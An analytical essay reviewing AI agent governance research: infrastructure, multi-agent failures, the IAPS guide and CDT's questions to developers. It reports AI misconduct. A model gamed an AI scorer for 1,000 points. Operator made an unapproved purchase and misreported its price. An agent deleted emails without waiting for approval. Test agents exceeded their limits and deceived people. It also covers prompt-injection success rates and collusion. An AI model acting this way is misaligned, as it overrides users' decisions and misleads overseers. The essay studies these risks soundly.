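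Attribution links actions and information to a particular agent, its user or someone else responsible. One research direction here is certification, in which someone vouches for a claim about an agent, such as which tools it can reach or whether it deletes confidential information after use, and others check the certificate before they deal with the agent. Certifiers would need supervision too, judging by the record of website certification. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking. Research that Chan and colleagues cite found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one, perhaps because a dubious site has more to gain from a seal of approval.

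Interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with websites, people and each other. An agent channel, for example, is a separate entrance for agents to a digital service. If a malicious prompt began to spread from agent to agent, an airline could close that entrance and keep selling tickets to people. Chan and colleagues thought the opportunity to set up such channels might be brief. In January 2025 agents struggled with websites designed for people, which gave them and their users a reason to prefer a simpler entrance. Agents have since improved a great deal, and services may now have to attract them with faster access or higher limits on requests.

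Response means detecting and remedying harmful actions. Incident reporting, for example, is difficult because the company that runs an agent may not see the harm the agent causes. If agent A passes malicious text to agent B, A's operator may never find out. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents themselves could report incidents involving other agents. This would also cover agents that people run on their own computers, where no company monitors them. But agents could file convincing false reports in large numbers, perhaps to distract a regulator from a real incident.

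Rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, are another kind of response. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that a rollback requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist after an agent takes irreversible actions.

Chan and colleagues decline to rank the nine directions, but they offer some advice for anyone with little money. Agent IDs and communication protocols are useful only once many parties adopt them, while rollbacks and tools for supervising an agent help even the first company that uses them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a later international document, describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behavior as less mature than the rest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a plausible reason. Companies can profit from a protocol that makes their agents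 more useful, but they have less to gain from tools for monitoring and reporting incidents, so governments may need to pay for some of those tools.

Dividing the field by function makes it easier to see which tools are missing and who could build them, including many companies that don't make agents. This approach leaves out harms that no single interaction causes, such as mass unemployment, which Chan and colleagues set aside to keep the subject manageable. Infrastructure also serves the interests of whoever builds it. A company that relies on advertising revenue might prefer a protocol that makes it hard for agents to block ads from other agents. A system that ties every agent to a named person could discourage whistleblowers, so Chan and colleagues suggest that in many cases only authorized parties should be able to see the name.

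### How groups of agents fail

Multi-agent risk is the risk that arises from agents' dealings with each other. Hammond and colleagues, a group of 44 that includes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel as advisers, exclude any danger that could arise in much the same way with one system. A hijacked agent that empties its user's bank account is therefore outside their scope, but an agent that passes the attack on to others is inside it. They distinguish three failure modes, according to whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate:

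- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate, although some or all of them could have done better without making any of the others worse off.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

Agents can come into conflict without being hostile. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can choose later. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if everyone had one, nobody could find a table. They also report results from GovSim, a test in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced of the 15 models avoided exhausting the resource only 54% of the time.

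Collusion can arise without a secret agreement. Two companies' pricing agents might each learn, without instruction from the companies, that matching a rival's price increase is more profitable than undercutting it.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can cause another. Agents that share a goal coordinate better if they can talk freely, but free communication also makes it easier for rivals to fix prices. It could also weaken safety methods in which one AI system supervises another, since these rely on the two not colluding. Making each agent more loyal to its user doesn't solve the problem either, because even perfectly loyal agents can come into conflict if their users want incompatible things.

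Hammond and colleagues then list seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another doesn't, so they may deceive each other or fail to strike a deal that would suit both.
- Network effects: small errors or changes spread through connected agents.
- Selection pressures: training and competition favor agents with undesirable traits, such as aggression.
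- Destabilizing dynamics: agents react to each other's reactions, as trading programs did in the 2010 "flash crash" of the US stock market.
- Commitment and trust: agents can't make promises that others believe, or they make threats that nobody can call off.
- Emergent agency: a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. Several agents might each carry out one innocent-looking step of a cyberattack.
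- Multi-agent security: groups of agents create new targets for attackers and new ways to attack.

The evidence for these factors is uneven, and where Hammond and colleagues found no suitable case, they ran small experiments. For network effects, they had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and the articles gradually lost factual accuracy.

For security, they trained a small model on texts which mention that certain phrases can trick a language model. They then asked it to write movie reviews that would score as highly as possible on a scale of 0 to 10. When the instructions said that another AI system would do the scoring, the model tricked the scorer into awarding 1,000 points about 4% of the time, though nobody had told it to cheat. When the instructions said that a person would do the scoring, the model never tried the trick.

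### The ambulance simulation

In a driving simulation by Hammond and colleagues, pairs of agents had to make way for an ambulance approaching from behind on a two-lane road, and they failed in 77.5% of runs. One agent was a copy of GPT-3.5 trained on US rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle pass. The other was a copy trained on Indian rules, under which they move left. The agents could not agree on a side beforehand. A separate vision model described each road scene in words, and the agents chose from simple actions such as moving to the right lane or keeping their speed.

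A run counted as a failure if the drivers' conflicting moves blocked the ambulance, so the failure rate is not a crash rate. The specialized pair failed in 31 of 40 runs, and ordinary copies of GPT-3.5 failed in 2 of 40. If the runs were independent, the specialized pair's true failure rate could plausibly be between about 62% and 88%, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

The simulation shows that two agents with the same goal can each follow a sensible rule and still fail together. Testing either driver alone might not have revealed this.

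The simulation gives little evidence of how often the problem would occur on real roads. Hammond and colleagues caution that they left out complex sensors and the continuous control that real driving requires. More importantly, they chose two rules that contradict each other, so the failure rate partly measures how consistently each model had learned its rule. Cars on a real road normally follow the same national rules. The simulation didn't test a closer parallel, which would be cars from two manufacturers with different unwritten habits, such as who goes first when two lanes merge.

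Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other, but they warn that more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse. The 77.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about the failures that may matter most in the long run.

One of the report's governance proposals is to test agents together before release. Rival developers would have to cooperate and may not want to reveal their products to each other, so Hammond and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes could help. They also expect trouble over liability. Courts can already hold several wrongdoers jointly responsible for one harm, but they must first decide who answers for each agent, and there is little law on that. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the report almost entirely omits the benefits of having many agents, such as greater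 robustness and less concentration of power. It is therefore a poor guide to whether a given system is worth its risks.

### Who governs the group

The Australian government commissioned *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* from the Gradient Institute, a research organization, partly to learn who could prevent a failure, which the three failure modes don't show. The report divides systems into three tiers. Under singular governance, one organization runs all the agents and can inspect or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organizations agree on common rules and infrastructure, much as national regulators and air traffic controllers do for a flight from Sydney to Singapore. In open environments nobody is in charge, as when a traveler's agent deals with an unknown ticket reseller.

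Controlling every agent doesn't prevent every failure. In one public experiment, several agents shared a set of files, and one of them asked another to use a contact list that had never existed. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The rest took the file as proof that a real list had been corrupted, and they all switched to recovering it, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to recover. The Gradient Institute's researchers suggest that a single owner could reduce this kind of failure by using several different models, which are less likely to share blind spots, and by making agents hand over work in a fixed format.

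The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report by Hammond and colleagues, has since moved from classifying risks to proposing measures. With the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, it held a workshop of 40 experts in Paris in 2026 and wrote a memo on principles and thresholds for governing groups of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, the announcement from September 2026, gives five areas for action:

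- Identify: develop standard agent IDs and registries of models.
- Evaluate: test how agents behave with other agents, including whether they collude.
- Monitor: watch continuously and contain problems automatically.
- Report: catch incidents before they spread.
- Incentivize: use liability, insurance and government purchasing to reward good behavior.

Several of these actions correspond to the functions in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Incentives are the main addition, since infrastructure is of little use if nobody has a reason to adopt it. Who should carry out each action was still under discussion at the September 10 seminar advertised in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026).

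The announcement does not specify a threshold at which extra measures would apply. The grades for single agents would not work as a threshold, because a group of modest agents can do things that none of its members can. A simple count would not work either, since a company's thousand help-desk agents may be easier to control than two strangers' agents negotiating a contract. It might be better to apply the measures when agents from different organizations start dealing with each other, because no single owner can then inspect and stop all of them. But this rule would exempt a bank or an army that ran a large and dangerous system entirely in-house.

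Automatic containment also needs a threshold. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that a kill switch works only if someone can specify in advance what should trigger it. Stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. But a group of agents negotiating contracts has no obvious equivalent to a price, which is a single number that everyone can see.

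## The IAPS field guide

Unlike the academic agendas, *AI Agent Governance*, which IAPS published in April 2025, is for readers who don't already follow AI research. Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz wrote it after reviewing the literature and interviewing experts. They also took ideas from finance and self-driving cars, two fields that already deal with machines acting for people. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, cites the guide in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

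Kraprayoon and colleagues call an AI system an agent if it can reach a goal by itself with almost no human guidance on the steps. An assistant that works out how to find the cheapest flight therefore counts, even if it has to ask before paying. The CNAS definition leaves that case unclear.

### What agents could do then, and now

The guide's table of test results shows how weak agents seemed in December 2024. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, people answered 92% correctly and the best agent 15%. On a suite of software, cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks from METR, agents did about as well as people on half-hour tasks but failed at most tasks of an hour or more. On a test of bug fixing, agents solved 4.8% of the problems that take a person one to four hours and none of the longer ones.

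The GAIA figure was already out of date when the guide came out. It is the score for GPT-4 with plugins from the 2023 paper that introduced the test. Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* page lists a score of 64% for an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released two months before the guide.

By June 2026 the top entry on the official *GAIA Leaderboard* had reached 93%, slightly above the human score. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) reports 74.6% for the strongest general-purpose agent on Princeton's leaderboard, which uses 165 public questions instead of the official leaderboard's private set. The best agent on Princeton's leaderboard got 65% on the hardest level, where GPT-4 with plugins had answered nothing correctly. However, GAIA checks only whether a short answer is right, so even a perfect score would provide little evidence about whether an agent can safely buy a ticket.

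The one-hour limit is also out of date. METR updated its estimates in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Kraprayoon and colleagues had cited research showing that the length of task AI could finish doubled every seven months. At that rate, the limit would have grown from one hour in April 2025 to about six and a half hours by November 2026. It reached about 40 hours instead, doubling about every 3.6 months, which is also the pace Faisal reports.

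These estimates have become less precise as the tasks have grown longer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a central estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite contained few tasks that long, and METR often had to estimate how long a person would need for them. The November update added longer tasks.

An agent also doesn't reliably finish every task shorter than its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that wants to know whether an agent can do a particular job therefore learns more by testing it on that job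 several times than by looking up its horizon.

Kraprayoon and colleagues were right to be cautious about what the tests measured, because benchmarks need clearly defined problems that can be scored, whereas real AI research has unclear goals and slow feedback. They expected planning research and analyzing results to be harder to automate than coding, and METR's newer tests support this. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

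Agents have improved more slowly at everyday errands than at coding. Looking back on what many had called "the year of the agent," IAPS (2025) described "mixed delivery": AI could automate much of software engineering but still struggled to use a computer as a personal assistant would. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that evaluations meant to last for years now become saturated within months. The figures in a printed guide will therefore usually go out of date quickly.

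### Two futures and four groups of risk

Kraprayoon and colleagues introduce the risks through two invented futures. In the better one, agents remind elderly people to take their medicine and arrange calls with their families, and only agents with an ID may trade on financial platforms. In the worse one, agents that nobody maintains anymore keep thousands of shell companies alive. The agents buy abandoned strip malls that look cheap, and property prices rise. They are still carrying out an old instruction, and no attack or rebellion is involved. *Law at the Speed of AI* later proposed credentials that expire when an agent loses its owner, which are aimed at this kind of case.

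The guide sorts risks into four groups:

- Malicious use: people use agents for disinformation, cyberattacks or dangerous biology. A chatbot can give instructions, but an agent could carry out the steps for someone who lacks the skill.
- Accidents and loss of control: these range from a wrong answer to a situation in which nobody can direct or stop an agent.
- Security risks: attackers reach an agent through its tools, its memory or other agents. They might, for example, alter its memory so that it takes them for an authorized user.
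- Other systemic risks: these appear only once agents are widespread, and include mass unemployment and concentration of power.

Accidents and loss of control are grouped together, though the risks are quite different. The group includes a 2022 crash that killed a Tesla employee using the company's Full Self-Driving feature, and also agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown. It also includes a gradual loss of control, in which a company hands its compliance and budgeting to agents, its staff forget how to do the work, and going back becomes too expensive even when the results are poor. Better testing might have prevented the crash, but it would do little to stop staff from losing their skills. For that, a company would need to keep people trained and a fallback ready.

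Kraprayoon and colleagues thought loss of control was unlikely given AI capabilities at the time. They suggested watching for three early signs: models that deceive, models that exploit loopholes in their goals, and models that can automate AI research.

Systemic risks can arise even when every agent does its job well. One example is "hyperswitching," in which assistants move millions of customers from one company to another over a small difference in price. If the company is a bank, the effect is close to a bank run, yet testing any one of those assistants would reveal nothing wrong. In the guide's political example, governments that stay in power by keeping enough supporters satisfied could need those supporters less if agents took over surveillance and repression.

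### Work areas and six open questions

The guide describes several areas of work: evaluating agents, managing their risks from design to retirement, encouraging beneficial uses, sharing the benefits, adapting the law, and finding out who could lead each effort. It ends with six questions:

1. How can people evaluate agents' performance and risks as agents become more autonomous and complex?
2. Which technical, legal and policy interventions would keep agents safe and transparent, and someone accountable for them?
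3. How can society distribute the benefits fairly?
4. What political and economic risks could widespread adoption bring?
5. How do existing policies and laws need to change?
6. What role should agents themselves play in governance?

Kraprayoon and colleagues call all six questions urgent and do not rank them. The questions differ greatly in scope. The second covers the guide's entire list of interventions, while the fifth leads to some specific proposals, such as including simulations with many agents in pre-release tests, or having a licensing body certify both a lawyer and the agent that the lawyer uses.

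On the third question, the guide mentions two possible approaches. A government could redistribute AI companies' profits as a universal basic income, for example through taxes, or it could guarantee people access to agents and the services they provide, such as tutoring. People could spend a basic income as they like, but access would matter more if agents became necessary for ordinary tasks such as filing for benefits.

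The sixth question is the most distinctive. Trusted agents could monitor other agents, enforce rules or settle disputes. This depends on knowing which agents deserve trust, so answering the sixth question requires at least a partial answer to the first.

One of the guide's work areas is encouraging defensive uses of agents, such as finding software flaws before criminals do, but the list of questions does not include it. IAPS has since devoted much of its work on agents to this area.

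### Five outcomes

Kraprayoon and colleagues sort interventions by their intended outcome. They borrow CSET's model, system and ecosystem layers to describe where a technical measure applies, but they assign a layer only to alignment and control. The other layers in this table are inferred from the examples.

| Outcome | Definition | Who can act | Layer | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The agent behaves as its principal would want, and people have reason to believe that it does | Mainly developers | Model | Matching an agent's attitude to risk to its user's; alignment tests |
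| Control | Outside constraints keep the agent within set limits | Deployers, service providers, and users who approve actions | System and ecosystem | Ways to stop an agent; ways to undo its actions |
| Visibility | People can observe and understand what the agent does and can do | Developers, deployers and tool providers | All three | Agent IDs; activity logs |
| Security and robustness | The agent resists attacks, protects data and works in difficult conditions | Mainly developers and deployers | Mostly system | Access control; isolated test environments |
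| Societal integration | Social, political and economic institutions can live with agents in the long term | Lawmakers, courts and standards bodies | Mostly outside the layers | Liability rules; fair access to agents |

Most alignment work happens when a developer trains the model. The guide gives agents special attention because this training carries over badly to them. Models that refuse harmful requests in a chat may comply when they control a browser. The guide also cites the ambulance simulation by Hammond and colleagues, but mistakenly says that the ambulances crashed, when they were only blocked.

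Each category comes with a short invented story. The one for alignment is about John, a freelance designer who uses an AI financial adviser. The adviser asks about his goals and his comfort with losses, and he gives cautious answers. When the market rises, it offers him mostly stable investments and a few growth stocks. The questionnaire is part of the software around the model, so alignment measures apparently don't have to be built into the model itself. The guide defines alignment relative to "a given principal," which leaves open whose wishes count. An adviser that steered John toward funds that pay its developer a commission would be well aligned if the principal were the developer.

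Control is meant to protect against failures of alignment. In the guide's example, an agent that moderates an online forum starts removing legitimate posts during an argument about a new law. It notices that it is flagging more posts although users are not reporting more, so it stops in an orderly way and hands the matter to human moderators. An orderly stop makes sense for an agent doing work that others depend on. But the example fits the definition of control poorly because the agent itself decides to stop, and an agent that misjudged the posts could also have misjudged its own record.

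The guide illustrates visibility with Sarah, a writer who receives a persuasive email from a potential client. An icon in the header identifies the sender as an AI agent, and she can click it to see who developed the agent and what it is for. This works because the sender cooperated. A scammer would leave the icon out, so Sarah would be better protected if her email service also marked or blocked automated messages that lack an ID. The visibility category also includes reward reports, in which developers document what an agent's training rewarded. These are useful to an auditor but would mean little to Sarah.

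Security and robustness covers both protecting an agent from attackers, for example by testing how it responds to hostile inputs, and protecting the public from an agent's users. The guide's story is about the second aim. In it, an agent is very good at finding unknown software flaws. Vetted security experts get access first so they can repair critical systems. Other researchers get access once the repairs are in place, and the public eventually gets a limited version.

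Societal integration covers questions that technical measures can't settle, such as who is liable for an agent's mistake. The category includes commitment devices, which let agents make binding promises to each other as people do with contracts and escrow accounts, and schemes to give everyone access to an agent.

### The AdGent case

The story for societal integration is about liability. A marketing firm uses AdGent, an agent that writes and places online advertisements, to promote a financial company's new product. AdGent chooses websites by how much engagement they produce. Because of an unforeseen flaw, it places the ads next to extremist content. The public is outraged, and the financial company's reputation suffers.

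An investigation finds that the marketing firm gave AdGent appropriate guidelines, that the financial company approved only the general strategy, and that the developer did not adequately test for unintended associations. Although the developer did not intend the placements, it bears primary responsibility and must compensate the financial company.

The verdict is plausible, but the facts in the story don't establish it. Whether inadequate testing is negligent depends on what a careful developer would have done. The story doesn't mention which tests the developer ran, what its competitors test for or what better testing would have cost. Failing to foresee the flaw isn't much of a defense, since the question is whether the developer should have foreseen it. It probably should have, because an agent that pursues engagement will find whatever pages engage people, and some of those will be extremist.

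Clearing the marketing firm is harder to justify. The firm let an agent choose websites, and there is no mention of anyone checking where the ads appeared. If the firm's guidelines ruled out extremist sites, AdGent ignored an instruction and the case against the developer is strong. If they did not, it is unclear why the investigators found the guidelines appropriate.

Strict or product liability would lead to the same result more directly, because the financial company would only need to show that a defect caused its loss. But courts are reluctant to apply product liability to software, and the purely financial loss would be another obstacle. In practice, much would depend on the financial company's contract with the marketing firm and the firm's contract with the developer, which the story leaves out.

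The story assumes that a "well-defined liability process" already exists. Kraprayoon and colleagues therefore show what having such a process would be like, but the choice between negligence and strict liability remains open. That choice affects how much developers test, because a developer can protect itself under negligence by testing as much as its competitors do, whereas strict liability gives it a reason to keep testing as long as another test costs less than the harm it would prevent.

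### Overlaps and a missing category

Measures from nearly every category could have helped with AdGent. A list of forbidden sites is a control measure, a log of placements provides visibility, and training the agent to consider its client's reputation is alignment. Many measures also fit more than one category. The guide lists isolated environments under security, although they also restrict what an agent can do and let developers test its alignment. It lists law-following agents under societal integration but describes them as a form of alignment work.

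Kraprayoon and colleagues accept that one intervention may serve several purposes, and they present the taxonomy as one possible arrangement. The overlaps do little harm to someone learning the field, but they would matter more to a foundation comparing spending on visibility and control, because the result would depend on which category it counted logs under.

Societal integration also differs in kind from the other four categories. They describe a property of an agent or of people's ability to oversee or control it, whereas liability law, which falls under societal integration, is a policy tool. Its main use may be to give companies a reason to invest in the other four.

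The guide has no separate category for privacy, which appears as a limit on other measures. Privacy laws may restrict a deployer's access to user data, and privacy concerns may affect how detailed logs are. The guide's definition of security includes data confidentiality, but that mainly covers breaches by outsiders. By contrast, CSET's workshop report includes privacy in the name of one of its objectives.

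The gap appears in the guide's optimistic scenario. In it, elderly people's favorite feature of their companion agents is a memory system that recalls events from their lives. A private company and local governments run the program together. Someone has to decide whether the company may analyze those memories, whether a relative may read them, and what happens to them after a death. An agent could be aligned, controllable, visible and secure while the company did whatever its terms of service allowed with the memories. Measures such as keeping less data, or storing it on the user's own device, have no obvious place in the taxonomy.

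Kraprayoon and colleagues describe most of the interventions as largely untested, but some readers have taken the taxonomy for a list of established practices. The law firm Baker Botts, for example, tells companies that the framework represents many current best practices. It also rewrites most of the categories as duties of the person or company an agent acts for, while Kraprayoon and colleagues assign much of the work to developers and service providers. A company that uses an AI agent to answer its email can't retrain the model or build an ID system for the whole web.

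### Is the field neglected?

Kraprayoon and colleagues describe agent governance as in its infancy and "relatively neglected compared to other areas of AI governance." As evidence, they note that only a small number of researchers work on it, mainly in civil society organizations, public research institutes and leading AI companies. The few funders include the UK AI Security Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Major conferences give the subject some attention, and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hosted a workshop on safe and trustworthy agents in 2024. Meanwhile, individual startups have raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build agents.

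The evidence supports the claim that the field was small in April 2025. The evidence that it was neglected is weaker, because the guide gives no totals for researchers or funding, either for agents or for any other part of AI governance. The comparison with startups includes a figure, but it shows little, since almost all public-interest research gets less money than the industry it studies.

The field has grown since. In September 2026, *When Agent Governance Helps* drew on 321 appraised sources, and governments have issued guidance specifically on agents. This doesn't prove that the neglect is over, because some of those sources may concern management or health care more than AI agents, and the use of agents has grown quickly too. A better measure, which nobody seems to have published, would compare the number of people working on a problem, such as how to undo an agent's actions, with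 the number of agents that already take such actions.

### What IAPS has published since

IAPS's later work on agents has concentrated on security. Its website lists eight later publications by Kraprayoon, the guide's lead author, of which six are about cybersecurity and two respond to White House policy documents. The most recent, *Honeypots for AI Agent Insider Threats*, treats an organization's own agents as a possible insider threat, like a dishonest employee. It proposes decoys that reveal unauthorized actions and names five areas for further technical research.

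Several of the reports develop an idea from the guide's story, in which access to an agent that finds software flaws is staged. IAPS calls the strategy "differential access" and describes three versions: promoting access for defenders, managing who gets it, and denying it by default. Another report recommends federal pilot programs in which AI tests the defenses of hospitals and public utilities that can't afford enough security staff. In the guide's pessimistic scenario, agents carry out a ransomware attack on hospitals.

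The guide's view that loss of control was unlikely for the time being is also out of date. In a 2026 memo, IAPS describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face as the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out a whole attack by itself, against its developer's intentions. IAPS calls the incident a warning shot and lists questions for Congress to ask the industry.

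Other IAPS reports address the guide's first question, on evaluation. One sets out five conditions for contracts between AI companies and outside experts who work inside them, so that a company can't easily weaken an unwelcome assessment. Another proposes a common format for reporting the risks of models that companies use internally before release. IAPS has also surveyed experts on which research is most urgent.

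IAPS returned to privacy in a memo on Kimi Claw, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot that can continuously access its users' files, apps and messages. IAPS compares the agent with TikTok, which collects data from a single app, and recommends four steps for the US government. It treats privacy partly as a national security issue because a company in Beijing holds the data. An American agent with the same access would raise most of the same questions for its users, such as what the company may infer from their messages and how long it may keep them.

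## Rights-focused agendas

In April 2025, Ruchika Joshi of CDT had asked all agent developers questions like those about Kimi Claw. Joshi's essay covers hacking and misuse, user data, user control, the identification of agents online, human-like design, and responsibility for harm. Joshi addresses developers because they are "ultimately responsible for the products they build," and asks them for evidence where many had offered only assurances. In May 2025, CDT published a longer brief on agents that covers the same six subjects, according to its newsletter *What Can AI Do For You?* (2025).

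### Hacking and misuse

Prompt injection is more dangerous for an agent than for a chatbot. Joshi's main evidence that developers haven't solved it is Anthropic's report that it blocked 88% of attempts while testing its experimental Computer Use agent, so about 12% succeeded.

The figure looks worse over many attempts. If a developer blocks a share b of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − bⁿ.

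| Share blocked | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 12% | 72% | Almost certain |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

At 88%, an attacker who tries six times is more likely than not to get through. But real attempts aren't independent, since an attack that fails once will probably fail again if repeated word for word. The table therefore exaggerates the threat from an attacker who has only one method. However, an attacker who finds a version that works can reuse it against everyone who has the same agent. The table also doesn't show the chance that a particular traveler's agent gets hijacked, which depends on how many of the pages it opens contain an attack.

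Anthropic's figure is a partial answer, but some developers gave less, releasing "beta" agents with little detail on their defenses and a warning to avoid sensitive tasks. A full answer would require a developer to say which kinds of attack it blocks, test against attackers who adapt to its defenses, and measure results in a way that allows comparison with other companies. Someone would also have to decide what failure rate is acceptable in finance or health care. The 88% figure describes an early experimental agent, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

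Joshi also asks how developers stop users from hacking with agents, but cites no case of it. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a brief for Stanford HAI, mentions a later case, the cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 as the first that AI had orchestrated.

### What agents know about their users

An agent that remembers more about its user can do more for them, but it can also leak more of their data. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* explains that user data has traditionally stayed within each app, whereas agents can store it for a long time across tools, devices and sessions. For example, an agent that books a doctor's appointment may have calendar data showing that its user prefers mornings and navigation app data showing how they like to travel.

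Joshi credits OpenAI with letting users delete their browsing data, chats and login sessions in one click. But most of Joshi's questions are about users who don't delete their data. Joshi asks what the agent keeps from one session to the next, whether the company uses that data to infer users' politics or mental health, and what the agent passes on to other services. A developer could answer with a retention period, a list of the inferences it makes and a list of the recipients.

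A developer should show that deleting an agent's memories works. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, found in July 2025 that the settings for deleting stored memories can behave unpredictably. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, study how the design of an agent's memory affects both privacy and usefulness. The July 2026 revision, *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), explains that deletion can fail because an agent may copy the same fact into summaries, caches and other records, which can remain after the original is removed. A developer could publish the score the researchers propose, which measures how much an agent still leaks after a deletion, separately for each kind of memory.

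In its brief on personalization, *It's (Getting) Personal* (2025), CDT expected that policymakers would soon have to weigh what many would call a tradeoff between privacy and usefulness. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the tradeoff depends partly on design. In their tests, having the agent store summaries made private facts much harder to extract and reduced personalization only slightly. In December 2025 CDT published a brief on designs for AI memory that let users see and control more of what a system retains.

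In the talk *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, Mireshghallah (2025) reported that GPT-4 leaked confidential information in 22% of scenarios with several parties, down from 95% for GPT-3.5. In half of those leaks, the model had acknowledged that it should protect the information. When models could draw on a persistent store of data, leakage rose from 0% to 20% over 50 queries. Although these models are old, the last result still shows the value of testing over many queries, since a developer who stopped after the first would have found no leaks.

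### The $31 eggs

A user asked OpenAI's Operator to find a nearby grocery store with the cheapest eggs. The agent reportedly bought a dozen for $31 without asking, and then misreported the price. OpenAI had said that Operator required its user's confirmation and automatically blocked high-risk tasks.

Joshi asks where developers set the threshold for approval, how reliably their software enforces it, and whether agents accurately report what they have done. OpenAI seems to have had a sensible rule about purchases, but the enforcement and the report both failed. Developers therefore need to publish how often their agents break the rules as well as the rules themselves, since a single purchase doesn't show whether this happens once in a hundred tasks or once in a million.

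Similar failures have continued. In February 2026 an AI security researcher at Meta told an agent built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source program, to recommend emails for deletion and wait for approval, but it deleted them without waiting. Genasci Smith and colleagues also cite an August 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorized actions outside the limits of the test in 19 of 122 cases. Some tried to deceive real people. That rate is closer to the kind of number Joshi wanted, although security tests provide little evidence of how often a shopping agent acts without permission.

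### Telling agents from people

Agents can browse, fill in forms and make purchases within seconds, and in April 2025 no standard existed for distinguishing their traffic from human traffic. Joshi warns that without one, nobody can reliably track or audit agents, even when they overwhelm a website or help to commit fraud. The essay cites no such incident.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over Comet, a browser agent from the company Perplexity. Amazon objected that Comet did not identify itself as an agent, threatened legal action and later sued. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant," so it shouldn't be bound by robots.txt, the file websites use to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. This argument is reasonable for one traveler checking one fare, but it is weaker when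 thousands of such assistants arrive at once, because the website pays for the traffic and has no way to negotiate with them.

Identifying agents is technically possible. ChatGPT Agent, for example, digitally signs each request, and a website can check the signature against a public key. The signature proves that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not that a particular person authorized it. Genasci Smith and colleagues want agents to carry short-lived credentials, each covering one task, that would let a bank or a shop verify the user, the company that runs the agent and the limits of the agent's authority.

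Joshi asks whether anyone could enforce identifiers without undermining privacy, anonymity and free expression. The credentials only partly resolve this. A bank needs to know whose agent is requesting a transfer, but a news site or a forum about an illness doesn't need to know whose agent is reading. If every website could demand all three facts, people would lose the anonymity they now have when browsing themselves. A better rule might let a website ask for the user's identity only when it would ask a human visitor for theirs.

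Joshi concedes that no single developer can solve this problem, so it fits awkwardly in a list of questions for developers. Congress could address it through Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which was still a discussion draft in August 2026. Under the bill, a federal standards agency would develop credentials and providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the bill doesn't require registered companies to use the credentials.

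### Human-like agents

Joshi worries that when a system has human mannerisms, people trust it more, tell it more, and become easier to manipulate. Tens of millions of people talk to AI companions daily, often for over an hour. Joshi also cites an OpenAI and MIT study, which found that long chatbot use by lonelier people correlates with worse well-being. The correlation doesn't show that the chatbots made them feel worse, because people who already feel worse may use chatbots more.

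All of this evidence is about chatbots and companions. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, trace the risk to the underlying language model, and so find it in even the simplest systems. An agent can also act on the trust it gains. Like a chatbot, it can charm a lonely person into a subscription, but if it has their card details it can also buy it.

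A developer could disclose which features it designed to encourage or discourage users' attachment to an agent, and let users adjust how human the agent seems. A notice that the user is talking to an AI may not be enough, since people treat such systems as human anyway. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests going further and making an agent's voice sound robotic.

### Who pays

Most developers of agents disclaim responsibility by supplying them "as is." Joshi objects to companies that call an agent a "research preview" while including it in their premium subscriptions, because they get the benefits of an early release and may avoid blame if something goes wrong. The European Union had also just dropped its AI Liability Directive, which would have let consumers sue for damage caused by an AI company's fault or omission.

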